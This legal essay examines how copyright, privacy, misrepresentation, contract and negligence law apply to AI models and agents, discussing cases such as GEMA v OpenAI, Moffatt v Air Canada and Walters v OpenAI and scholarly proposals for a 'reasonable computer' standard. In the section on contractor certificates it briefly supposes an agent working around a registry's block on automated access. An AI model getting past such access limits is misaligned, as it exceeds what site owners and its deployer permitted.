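In *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". The judge did not think Harrison had copied on purpose, but concluded that his subconscious had supplied a tune it already knew would work, and that this was still infringement. If forgetting were an excuse, the original composer would go unpaid, and a songwriter's claim to have forgotten would be almost impossible to disprove.

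That rule never depended on how good anyone's memory was, so lack of intent to copy is no defense when an AI system reproduces a song it has processed. Copying may even be easier to prove, because the developer's records can show whether the song was in the training data. People may memorize songs, and nobody suggested that Harrison's brain was an unlawful copy of "He's So Fine", but a court in Munich has now decided that a model may not memorize them.

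GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld its claims. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot would repeat large parts of them word for word when given simple requests. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, reports that the court found the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and treated this memorization as a reproduction in itself. The court found that the chatbot's answers also infringed. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

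This makes compliance hard because a filter can block an answer that contains the lyrics but does not remove them from the weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says that the court accepted that removal is difficult but still put the burden on the provider. The article suggests combining filters with licenses or retraining for future versions. If the model itself is the copy, only a license or retraining fully resolves the court's objection.

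OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, as MME (2026) reports, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). On July 31, the same Munich court also ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". That judgment was not final either. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. These files lose some detail, but people still regard them as copies because they reproduce something very close to the original.

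The comparison works for lyrics that a model repeats almost perfectly, but it is much weaker for the millions of works that leave only a faint trace in the weights and that nobody can extract. This difference may explain part of the conflict with *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), in which the English High Court held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A rule based on what people can extract from a model would be consistent with much of both decisions, although the two courts also disagree about principle.

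The Munich judges expected the EU's top court to clarify the law in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. That clarification now looks doubtful. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on November 3, 2026, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes his advice to declare those questions inadmissible. The court does not have to follow his advice, but if it does, it may not settle the status of a memorized work until another case, perhaps OpenAI's own.

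### Practical obscurity

Much information about people is public but hard to find. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists used the Freedom of Information Act to request the FBI's criminal history file on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. They argued that the arrests and convictions in such a file were already public record somewhere.

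The US Supreme Court refused them the file. It saw a great difference between scattered records that someone might find by visiting courthouses and police stations across the country and a single summary of them. It found that Medico had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records. It also noted that computers can keep information that "would otherwise have surely been forgotten" long before a person turned 80, when the FBI discarded such files.

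The court protected Medico by keeping one central file private, but an AI agent can compile its own file from county records. Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to search one county's records. Searching 3,000 counties would take 1,000 hours and cost $30,000 at $30 an hour, so hardly anyone would do it to check on a prospective tenant. If an agent can search the counties that have put their records online for two cents each, the search costs at most $60. The *Reporters Committee* decision does not prevent this, because it limits what federal agencies must release, not what a landlord may look up. Low-cost searching therefore removes almost all practical obscurity without anyone breaking a rule.

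Rules that count on forgetting were meant to let people live down their past and move about without a permanent record. The Supreme Court came close to saying so in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that attempts to retrace someone's movements used to be limited by a lack of records and "the frailties of recollection". The court replaced that practical limit with a legal one by holding that the police generally need a warrant for such records.

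Lawmakers can do the same for private searches. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's top court required Google to remove a link to an old newspaper notice about a man's debts from the results of searches for his name. The ruling restored the notice's obscurity by making it harder to find, but let the newspaper keep it online. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally stops companies that sell background reports from including lawsuits or arrests more than seven years old. But the restriction applies to the seller of the report, and a landlord whose own AI agent gathers the same records from court websites is not selling a report to anyone. The landlord could therefore still reject an applicant over a ten-year-old eviction suit that a screening company would have to leave out.

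## Reasonable reliance by people and by agents

The law on reliance, which means acting on another's statement, developed among people who mostly had to take each other's word. An AI agent can now make the statement that a person relies on, or rely on a statement that a person makes. A landlord's agent that can search thousands of county records for a tenant's past can also check what people tell it, which few human managers have time to do.

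### Three kinds of reliance

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to act. The person it misleads can often sue but usually has to show reliance. American courts have used three versions of that requirement, which the US Supreme Court compared in *Field v. Mans* (1995).

In 1987, William and Norinne Field sold land to a company controlled by Philip Mans, who personally guaranteed $187,500 of the price. If the company transferred the land without the Fields' consent, the unpaid balance would fall due at once. The company transferred it anyway. The next day, Mans wrote to ask the Fields to waive their rights, saying he wanted to bring a new partner into his business. He did not mention the transfer. They asked for $10,500, he offered $500, and the correspondence ended. More than three years later, after Mans had filed for bankruptcy, the Fields' lawyer found the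 transfer at the registry of deeds.

Bankruptcy cancels most debts but not those that come from fraud. The lower courts canceled this one anyway, because they thought a prudent person would have checked the registry. Mr. Field had even heard in 1988 that someone else claimed to own the land. The Supreme Court sent the case back because those courts had applied too strict a test. It counted how the 46 states that had settled the point by 1978 treated reliance in fraud cases:

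| Kind of reliance | What the misled person must show | States |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | They acted on the statement | 5 |
| Justifiable | They acted on it, and its falsity was not obvious to someone with their knowledge | 36 |
| Reasonable | They acted on it as a careful person would, after any checks a careful person would make | 5 |

The court adopted the middle version, which is also the rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under section 540, a buyer may rely on a seller's statement that land is free of mortgages, even if the buyer could have learned the truth by walking across the street to the register of deeds. But under section 541, someone who is shown a one-eyed horse and buys it as "sound" cannot recover, because the slightest inspection would have revealed the defect. The test depends on the particular buyer, since a fault that an experienced horseman would see at a glance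 may not be obvious to a beginner.

The rule protects listeners less when the speaker was careless rather than dishonest. Section 552 makes a business liable if it carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business dealings and they lose money by justifiably relying on it. But a companion section bars the claim if the listener was careless in relying on the information, even though the same carelessness would not bar a claim against a liar.

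### Why listeners rarely have to check

In the Restatement's example, the buyer is excused for not checking the register mainly because the seller lied. Checking would have been easy, since the register is just across the street. At the argument before the US Supreme Court, the Fields' lawyer quoted Judge Frank Easterbrook's view that "victims of intentional torts need not take special precautions". A seller who hides a mortgage cannot blame the buyer for being trusting, just as a burglar cannot blame a homeowner for leaving a window open.

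English judges have been just as reluctant to blame the listener. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor agreed to buy a colleague's house and join his practice. The court let him cancel the deal even though he had not examined papers that would have shown how little the practice earned.

It is also more practical for the seller to disclose a mortgage than for each buyer to look for it. If twenty possible buyers each spend half a day at the registry, they use up ten working days finding out what the seller already knew. Agents can search with little effort, which removes most of that waste but does not make the lie any less wrong.

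Many American courts have moved toward the stricter test. *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (Gergen, 2018) describes how they came to treat "justifiable" as if it meant "reasonable", and then used that test to dismiss cases at the outset. Most claims against lower-tier law schools over misleading employment statistics were dismissed this way. Gergen argues that the change was an unintended side effect of courts dropping an older requirement that the speaker must have meant the listener to rely. This change matters more for agents than for people, because a test based on what a careful listener would check is much more demanding when the listener can check almost everything.

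### An airline's chatbot

The best-known case of a person relying on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights, applied within a week and did not get the reduction.

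To win, Moffatt had to prove a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss, and the tribunal found all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust, or have to check one part against another.

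It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, so the damages appear to be $20 too low.

The case has little formal weight. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada supplied neither its contract terms nor any evidence about how the chatbot worked. In *Chatbots duty of care*, Wong nevertheless considered it the only decision directly on point. The decision's reasoning on reliance is persuasive for a person in Moffatt's position, because both statements came from the same company and neither looked more official. It would be less persuasive if Moffatt had sent an AI agent to book the flights, since the agent could have opened the link in under a second.

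### A journalist who had doubts

A Georgia court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had given ChatGPT a web link and asked it to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. After two more tries, it produced a summary falsely stating that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the suit was filed.

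Riehl was an unusually well-prepared reader. Goldman (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that systems like ChatGPT can generate false information, and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters sued for defamation, which concerns damage to reputation and does not require the victim to have relied on anything, but the decision still depended partly on whether a reader would believe the output. The judge noted that OpenAI's system had "repeatedly warned" Riehl of possible errors (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025), and she held that no reasonable reader in his position would have taken the summary as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes this as one of three grounds for the decision.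 Another was that Walters, a public figure, could not show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth (Mealey's, *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him*, 2025).

The ruling does not settle what happens when a reader with no special knowledge believes an accusation and acts on it, such as by refusing someone a flat. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks the case is worth revisiting partly because of what it left unresolved. The general disclaimers might still protect OpenAI in such a case. But Riehl also had warnings about the particular answer he received, and those are much better evidence that nobody should have believed it.

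### False statements by chatbots in English law

English courts have not yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf of" a person or company. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed the question in its statement, drafted by Lavy and colleagues. English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) notes.

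Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the Taskforce's position on each type of claim:

- **Negligent misrepresentation.** A business can be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it, or if it implies that the chatbot's statements are true. A chatbot on a company's own website would probably meet that test, so Moffatt might well have won in England too. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without any knowledge or belief about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.
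- **Deceit.** A person is liable only if they knew enough about what the AI would say and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true.
- **Defamation.** The claimant must show that the defendant published the output.

For negligent misrepresentation, the Taskforce would have courts examine decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than the false answer itself. The *Moffatt* tribunal instead inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that the airline did not explain. The Taskforce's approach is fairer to a company that tested its chatbot well, but harder on a customer who has a $650 claim and no access to the test results.

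Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says that in defamation law, a company is more likely to count as a publisher if someone reviews the AI's output before it goes out. This could discourage review, but the risk is limited because a company is also more likely to count as a publisher if it uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. Warnings matter here, as they did in Georgia. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a clear notice that text is AI-generated and may contain errors can affect whether the text is defamatory at all.

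A listener's own carelessness can reduce the damages they recover, a rule English lawyers call contributory negligence. In the Taskforce's example, a driver follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. Enyo Law adds that courts are less likely to blame ordinary users than commercial ones. A company whose agents routinely accept other systems' statements should expect courts to treat it as a commercial user.

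### Better chatbots and the same disclaimers

Suppose Moffatt could have checked the fare rules in five minutes, and that those minutes were worth $3. A wrong answer cost about $650. By the reasoning of the Hand formula, checking was worthwhile if the chatbot gave wrong answers more often than

3 ÷ 650 ≈ 0.46%

or about one time in 217. If it was wrong one time in 20, the expected loss from trusting it was $32.50, and a careful customer would have checked. If it was wrong one time in 1,000, the expected loss was 65 cents, and checking would have wasted time. So reliance does become more reasonable as accuracy rises, at least for modest sums. For a tenant who asks whether a boiler with a yellow flame is safe to use, even an error rate of one in 10,000 leaves an expected loss of £100 on a £1 million injury, and a call to an engineer costs less.

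Average accuracy can be misleading, though, because a model that is right 99.9% of the time overall may still be very unreliable when asked to summarize a document it cannot open. Users should care about how reliable the system is on the kind of question they are asking, and usually only the developer or deployer has figures for that.

General disclaimers have the same weakness. "AI can make mistakes" is true whether the error rate is one in ten or one in a million, and it appears beside both good and bad answers. As errors become rarer, the disclaimer becomes less informative. Expecting users to act on it also becomes less realistic, because someone who has checked 500 answers and found no errors will probably stop checking. By contrast, a user who is warned that the system could not open the file knows which answer to doubt.

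English courts have long considered how people use advice when deciding whether a disclaimer protects the person who gave it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave an advertising agency a favorable reference for one of the bank's customers, but gave it "without responsibility". The agency lost money when the customer failed, and the disclaimer defeated its claim against the bank. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor who had valued a house rely on a disclaimer against an ordinary home buyer. The surveyor knew that buyers of modest houses commonly trusted such valuations instead of paying for a second survey.

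A company that advertises its chatbot as an expert assistant, and cuts staff because customers use it, looks more like the surveyor than the bank. Wong similarly argues that if a person gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee, it would be odd for a general disclaimer to eliminate her duty. He also rejects the view that anything a chatbot says extends its provider's duty, because users can manipulate chatbots into strange answers.

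As a chatbot becomes more accurate, a customer can more easily prove that it was reasonable to rely on it, but will find it harder to prove that the deployer was careless. A deployer whose chatbot gets one fare question in 100,000 wrong can argue that it took every reasonable precaution. If that argument succeeds, the customer bears the loss under the Taskforce's approach. For statements about the company's own prices, the simpler solution is to make the company honor them. If each wrong answer costs $650, one error in 100,000 costs the company less than a cent per question.

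### The contractor's certificate

The building agent also receives statements, and it accepted a contractor's certificate that the boiler was safe. Suppose the contractor never visited the flat, and the public register of gas engineers shows that his registration had lapsed before he signed the certificate.

A preliminary doubt is whether a machine can be deceived at all. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement can count in criminal law even if someone submits it to a device that responds without human involvement. In *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007), an English judge accepted that a company can bring a civil claim when a false statement misleads a system set up to process it.

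Actual reliance may be easier to prove for an agent than for a person. The company could take the agent's saved state from the day it decided and run the decision 100 times with the certificate and 100 times without it. If the agent books an engineer 95 times without the certificate and only 5 times with it, the certificate clearly made the difference. Nobody can run this test on a manager, and running it on an agent requires the same version of the model and a complete record of the information the agent had when it decided.

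Justification is harder. One could argue that an agent's reliance is almost never justifiable:

1. A listener cannot recover if a cursory examination would have shown that the statement was false.
2. What counts as cursory depends on the listener's own abilities. An experienced horseman must notice more than a beginner does, and a South Carolina court quoted in *Field* also considered the parties' "means of knowledge".
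3. An agent can search a public register in two seconds, with less effort than a person needs to look a horse in the face.
4. If a public record contradicts a statement, its falsity is therefore obvious to an agent, and the agent's deployer cannot recover for relying on it.

On this view, the Fields would have lost if an agent had managed their mortgage. The US Supreme Court gave the argument some support by writing that the personal nature of the test "cuts both ways".

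The third step is weak because it treats an easy search as if it were a glance. The buyer in the Restatement's example only had to cross the street to find the mortgage, and he could still recover. The horse's missing eye was visible on the horse, while the mortgage appeared in a separate document that the buyer had to find. Searching a register is an investigation, however fast the search is. An agent does face an obvious defect, like the missing eye, if the certificate gives the wrong address or if an entry showing the lapsed registration is already in its context window.

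### Liars, costs and forged registers

Accepting the argument would also reward dishonest contractors. Suppose a contractor charges £80 for a certificate and types it without visiting. If agents check the register and reject nine fakes out of ten, he still makes an average of £8 for a minute's work. If a deployer that missed the lie could never sue, he would have little to lose. Now suppose he has to pay when a boiler leaks, and one in 500 of the accepted certificates leads to a £1 million injury. Each attempt then costs him an expected £200, so liability makes lying unprofitable where the agents' checks did not, provided he has the money or someone can catch him.

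Checking also takes more money and staff time than it might seem. If a property company's agent receives 2,000 factual statements a month and compares each with 50 sources, it runs 100,000 searches, which cost £2,000 at 2p each. If 1% of those searches wrongly flag a contradiction, perhaps because two engineers share a name, someone has to look into 1,000 false alarms, which takes 83 hours at five minutes each. A sensible operator would therefore check every gas certificate but almost never check claims about paint colors.

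An agent may be unable to check a registry that requires a login or a fee, keeps old files on paper, or blocks automated visitors. If it works around a block to verify a certificate, it may create a worse problem than the one it was trying to prevent. Courts should treat a record as within an agent's reach only if the agent could lawfully access it. A deployer that denied its agent access to a free public register is in a weaker position, because it chose that limit.

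Dishonest people will also adapt to agents' checks. A contractor can build a convincing copy of a register, or make a false claim seem well supported by putting it on several websites, even though pages that repeat the contractor's own statement are all one source. An agent that has checked a forged page may be more confident than a manager who never looked, and it would be perverse to penalize the deployer because its agent tried to check. A good check uses an address for the register that the developer obtained independently, not a link in the certificate.

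It helps to separate the claims that could follow a leak, since the same failure to check matters differently in each:

| Claim | What the court should ask | Effect of not checking the register |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant against the company | Did the company take reasonable care? | Strong evidence of carelessness |
| Company against a lying contractor | Did the company act on the lie, and was its falsity in plain view? | None, unless the agent already had the contradicting record |
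| Company against a careless contractor | Did both take reasonable care? | Reduced damages, or no claim under the Restatement |

The tenant can fairly complain that the company did not check, because she lied to no one and a two-second search could have protected her from a deadly gas. The contractor cannot complain in the same way. If the company pays her £1 million, it should be able to recover its whole loss from a contractor who lied, because the House of Lords held in 2002 that a fraudster cannot reduce the damages by pointing to the victim's carelessness. If the contractor was honest but confused the flat with another, and a court put 30% of the blame on the company for not checking, the company would recover £700,000.

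This arrangement still gives deployers a reason to check, without giving liars a defense. But it depends on courts applying the justifiable-reliance test as the Restatement describes it. A court that has drifted from that test in the way Gergen describes might well dismiss the company's claim against the liar because the company's agent could easily have checked.

### Terms that people do not read

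Contract law is much less forgiving toward people who do not check. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner in Wales signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print. The machine did not work, but the small print excluded her claim and bound her because she had signed. American lawyers call this rule the duty to read. Unlike most rules on human attention, it requires more than people can manage. A customer buying a lamp would need an hour to read 15,000 words of terms at 250 words a minute.

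Courts have applied the rule less strictly where nobody signs. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1988), an advertising agency kept 47 photographic transparencies about two weeks too long, and the library that lent them billed it £3,783.50 under a term in the delivery note. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the charge because the library had not done enough to draw attention to such an unusual term.

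American courts apply a similar idea to websites. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software by clicking a button, and the license terms appeared only further down the page. The court held that a reasonably prudent user would not have known about them. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the court held that an uncluttered screen with a visible link to the terms gave users enough notice. Judges in such cases examine font sizes, colors and the distance between a link and a button.

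Asking what a prudent person would notice on a web page makes little sense for an agent that reads the text or code behind it. The agent can read pale gray letters at the bottom as easily as the headline, and it can get through 15,000 words in seconds. If courts asked what a prudent agent would notice instead, nearly every online term would bind. A website could even include a £500 cancellation fee in text that agents read and people cannot see.

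Agency law does not directly cover software, but the case of the roofers and the shingles suggests that it supports the same conclusion. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software on both sides to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

Still, there are good reasons to keep the human test for consumers. The notice rules govern how companies design their pages as well as how customers read them, and a company that hides a fee from people should not benefit because some customers use software. But if a customer's agent told her about the fee and she told it to go ahead, she had better notice than almost any human reader of small print, and how the page displayed the fee no longer matters.

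A business that sends an agent to buy supplies deserves less protection. It chose a tool that reads everything and can be instructed to reject certain terms, and the seller may reasonably assume that the business gave such instructions. Courts could hold the business to any term its agent received in readable form, except, as in *Interfoto*, terms so unusual that the seller should have pointed them out. Without that exception, sellers would have a reason to have their agents bury one bad clause among 10,000 harmless ones, where the buyer's agent might give it too little weight.

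### When both sides use agents

Suppose the property company sells its building, and an agent represents each side. The buyer's agent asks whether there are any known gas faults. The seller's agent says there are none, although its archive contains the yellow-flame message.

A buyer's agent can search every public register, but however fast it works, it cannot search the seller's archive. The seller should therefore be responsible for what is in its own records. A seller that can search its archive in a minute also has less excuse for a false answer than one that relied on a manager's memory.

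The harder problem is that no human lied, and by the Taskforce's reasoning deceit requires a person who intended the false statement or was reckless about its truth. If the seller's managers knew nothing about the answer, the buyer may have to claim for negligence instead, and the buyer's own carelessness can then reduce the damages. A company that replaced its sales staff with agents could therefore be better protected from liability for false statements than one whose staff lied.

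Two existing English rules would limit that advantage. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a person whose false statement leads someone to contract with them must pay damages unless they prove they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A seller whose agent never searched the archive would struggle to prove that. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), the judge accepted that a buyer's carelessness could in principle reduce damages for a careless misstatement, but he declined to reduce them because the seller had answered the buyer's questions intending the buyer to rely on the answers.

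That is a sensible rule for agents too. If the buyer's agent asks a direct question and gets a false answer, the seller should not be able to argue that the buyer could have discovered the truth elsewhere. The result should be different if the buyer's agent had already found a contradicting record and went ahead, because a buyer who only pretends to believe a statement in order to sue over it later has not relied on it. The obvious cases involve prices. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, for example, software traded at 250 times the market rate. If an agent had logged such a price as an error, its deployer could hardly claim to have been misled by the price.

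Agents can also avoid many of these disputes by exchanging evidence along with their statements. The body that runs the gas register could add a digital signature, a code that only it can produce but anyone can check, to each certificate. The buyer's agent could then verify the certificate without trusting the seller or a website that might be forged. The signature would show who issued the certificate and that nobody had altered it, but not whether an engineer had looked at the flame.

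According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce left out of its statement how AI forms contracts. English companies therefore have little guidance on these deals. They can resolve much of the uncertainty by agreeing beforehand which answers each side may rely on without checking, and how long each agent must keep the records its answers are based on.

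## Comparing an agent with people, with other agents, or with both

To decide whether a company's agent searched, checked or warned enough, a court has to compare it with a person, machine or group, which lawyers call the comparator. Courts have nearly always used a careful person, as does Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard. Some scholars would compare AI systems with other AI systems, and one would compare them with both people and machines. The choice can decide who pays when, for example, a boiler leaks. It may also change what the law expects of people, who could be compared with a machine that does a job better than they do.

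### One agent, five results

Suppose careful human managers act on 70% of the safety warnings they receive, the typical building agent on 45%, and the best agent on 95%. The property company's agent, which ignored the yellow flame, acts on 60%.

| Comparator | Warnings acted on | The company's agent, at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable human | 70% | Falls short |
| Reasonable machine, if that means the typical agent | 45% | Passes |
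| Reasonable machine, if that means the best agent | 95% | Falls short |
| Mixed group, with people managing three-quarters of all flats | 64% | Falls short |
| Mixed group, with people managing half of all flats | 58% | Passes |

The company's agent is equally good in the last two rows. It passes in the last one only because mediocre agents have replaced better human managers elsewhere.

These percentages describe a whole record, while a court in an ordinary negligence case looks at one failure to act on one message. The proposals for AI differ on whether the whole record or the single failure should decide the case.

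Comparing an agent with a human manager helps jurors, who know roughly what a careful manager does. It also sets a useful minimum. Any competent manager would have sent an engineer on the day the tenant wrote, so an agent that did nothing that day fails the test. But a human manager might have forgotten the message after fourteen months, so by then the comparison is too generous to the agent unless the court also applies the superior-ability rule.

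It is also unclear how many people an agent should be compared with. No single person does the job of an agent that manages 40,000 flats. A hundred managers with 400 flats each would need a shared repair system, which might well have kept the yellow flame on a list of open faults. A fair human comparison for a large deployer is therefore a well-run office, which forgets much less than one busy manager.

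### Abbott's reasonable computer

The idea of a machine comparator comes from Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), which proposes two changes to American law. Courts would first apply the same negligence test to makers of machines that do people's jobs as they apply to people. Later, once the machines were safer than people, courts would judge both against a machine.

Abbott explains the first change with three accidents at a building site:

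1. A crane operator misjudges the drop-off point and lowers a steel frame onto a passerby.
2. A crane tips over in normal use and lands on a passerby.
3. A computer running an unmanned crane misjudges the drop-off point and lowers a steel frame onto a passerby.

In the first case, the injured person must prove that the operator was careless. In the second, the maker of the defective crane is strictly liable, however careful it was. American law also applies strict liability in the third case, although the mistake is the same as the operator's. Abbott would require proof of carelessness there, as in the first case. Under that approach, a cracked boiler valve in the property company's building would still be an ordinary product defect, but an agent that ignored a gas warning would be judged by the test that applies to a manager.

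The main argument for this change is that strict liability makes machines more expensive than people and so delays the use of safer machines. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion, and each drives ten billion miles. Together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total only to 101, while replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer would reduce it to 20. Abbott concludes that, at some point, lawmakers should weaken the incentive to perfect safe machines to get more of them into use.

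The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that strict liability would keep the second computer off the road. Abbott cites a finding that 94% of crashes involve human error. If courts treated every such error as careless, human drivers would pay for 94 of every 100 injuries they caused. A maker liable for every injury its cars caused would pay for fewer than that once the cars were more than 6% safer than human drivers. If courts blamed drivers for only half of the injuries, the cars would have to be more than twice as safe. The computer in Abbott's example is ten times as safe, so strict liability should mainly discourage machines that are only slightly safer than people. The proposal would change less in England, where strict liability rarely covers standalone software.

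To be judged under the negligence test instead of strict liability, makers would have to prove that their machine was probably safer than a person on average. An injured person could challenge the proof. In Abbott's example, Tesla forecasts one death per 200 million miles, but the actual rate turns out to be one per 50 million, so strict liability applies again.

Once a machine passes this test, the court asks whether its act was careless, as it would if a person had done the same thing. Abbott imagines a car that is ten times safer than people overall but only half as safe in rain. If it crashes in the rain, its maker still gets the negligence test but will probably lose under it. Similarly, a developer could show that its building agent prevented more accidents than human managers did and still have to pay for the ignored gas warning. In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) adds that judging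 the activity would be simpler than judging the design. That seems right for the tenant, who can show what the agent did with her message much more easily than what was wrong with its training.

### What would make an algorithm reasonable

Under Abbott's second change, if a self-driving Audi hit a child, a court could judge it by the stopping distance of a self-driving Volvo. Abbott leaves open whether the reasonable computer is the customary, average or safest one. In the example of the building agents, that choice moves the standard from 45% to 95%.

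*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) tries to define the idea more fully. Chagal-Feferkorn's earlier work had pointed out the anomaly that a misdiagnosed patient faces different rules depending on whether the diagnosis came from a doctor or an algorithm. The 2021 article concludes that reasonableness generally suits algorithms that learn, and proposes a standard that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

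Allowing for those differences could help either side in the building agent's case. The agent can search fourteen months of messages with almost no effort, so a court should expect more searching from it than from a person. It may also fail to see why a yellow flame matters. If the court expected less judgment from it because of this, the tenant would bear the resulting harm. *Vaughan* counts against lowering the standard in this way, especially because the company chose its agent, whereas Menlove did not choose his intelligence.

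A major practical advantage of a machine comparator is that a court can test it. Abbott expected this to be easy, since computers largely follow fixed rules. Agents built on language models may respond differently each time, so a test would show the percentage of runs in which an agent took a given action. An expert could give ten rival agents the same inbox and contractor's certificate, and run each one 100 times. If eight of them each booked an engineer in more than 90 runs, the tenant would have better evidence of what a reasonable agent does than any witness could give about a reasonable manager.

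The test is much less informative if the rival agents are not independent. Kolt warns that agents that look different may be built on the same few models and so behave in highly correlated ways. If all ten shared a model with the company's agent and all ten missed the message, the court would have learned that the model has a blind spot, not that missing a gas warning is acceptable.

### Diamantis's combined rate

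Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, rejects both comparators when used alone. People set too low a bar, because AI can and should do better than they do at many tasks. Other algorithms are often too few to provide a baseline. Diamantis would therefore combine them. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the average for everyone doing the same activity, human and AI together:

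baseline = (injuries by people + injuries by AI) ÷ (miles driven by people + miles driven by AI)

Suppose people drive 900 million miles a year and injure 3 people per million miles, while AI systems drive 100 million miles and injure 1 per million. Together they cause 2,700 + 100 = 2,800 injuries in a billion miles, so the baseline is 2.8 injuries per million miles. A small newcomer whose cars injure 2.5 people per million miles is below the baseline and pays nothing.

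Some years later, people and AI systems drive 500 million miles each. If their injury rates have not changed, there are 1,500 + 500 = 2,000 injuries and the baseline is 2.0 per million miles. The newcomer's cars are as safe as before, but they now count as negligent, so the company must pay for the injuries they cause.

Diamantis lists this tightening as one of three advantages. The other two are that a baseline exists even when there are very few algorithms, and that firms have a reason to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall.

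The claim about having few algorithms is true but less helpful than it sounds. If only one AI system does the activity, the combined rate lies between its own rate and the human rate, so the system passes whenever it is safer than the average person. For driving, this means the test compares the system with the average human driver, including drunk and distracted ones, and British lawmakers chose a higher standard than that.

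The claim about which algorithms firms will release depends on whether a new algorithm replaces human drivers or other AI systems. If the baseline is 2.0 injuries per million miles, a new algorithm with a rate of 2.5 that takes over 100 million miles from human drivers prevents 50 injuries, but its firm has to pay for the 250 it causes. If the baseline is 2.8 and the same algorithm takes those miles from AI systems with a rate of 1, it causes 150 extra injuries and its firm does not have to pay for any injuries.

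Liability under this test also drops to zero once a company's injury rate falls below the baseline. If the baseline is 2.8 injuries per million miles, and a company's fleet drives 100 million miles at an average cost of $100,000 per injury, cutting the rate from 2.9 to 2.7 saves the company $29 million. Cutting it further to 1.7 prevents another 100 injuries but saves the company nothing, unless it expects the baseline to fall.

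### What an average can hide

A company can influence its average by choosing where its agent works. Suppose the figures for one year look like this:

| | Human miles | Human injuries per million | AI miles | AI injuries per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 500 million | 1.0 | 90 million | 1.5 |
| City streets | 500 million | 5.0 | 10 million | 6.0 |
| All roads | 1,000 million | 3.0 | 100 million | 1.95 |

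The AI is worse than people both on highways and in cities. It looks better overall only because it does most of its driving on highways. It easily passes against the combined baseline of about 2.9, but it would fail on both kinds of road if each had its own baseline.

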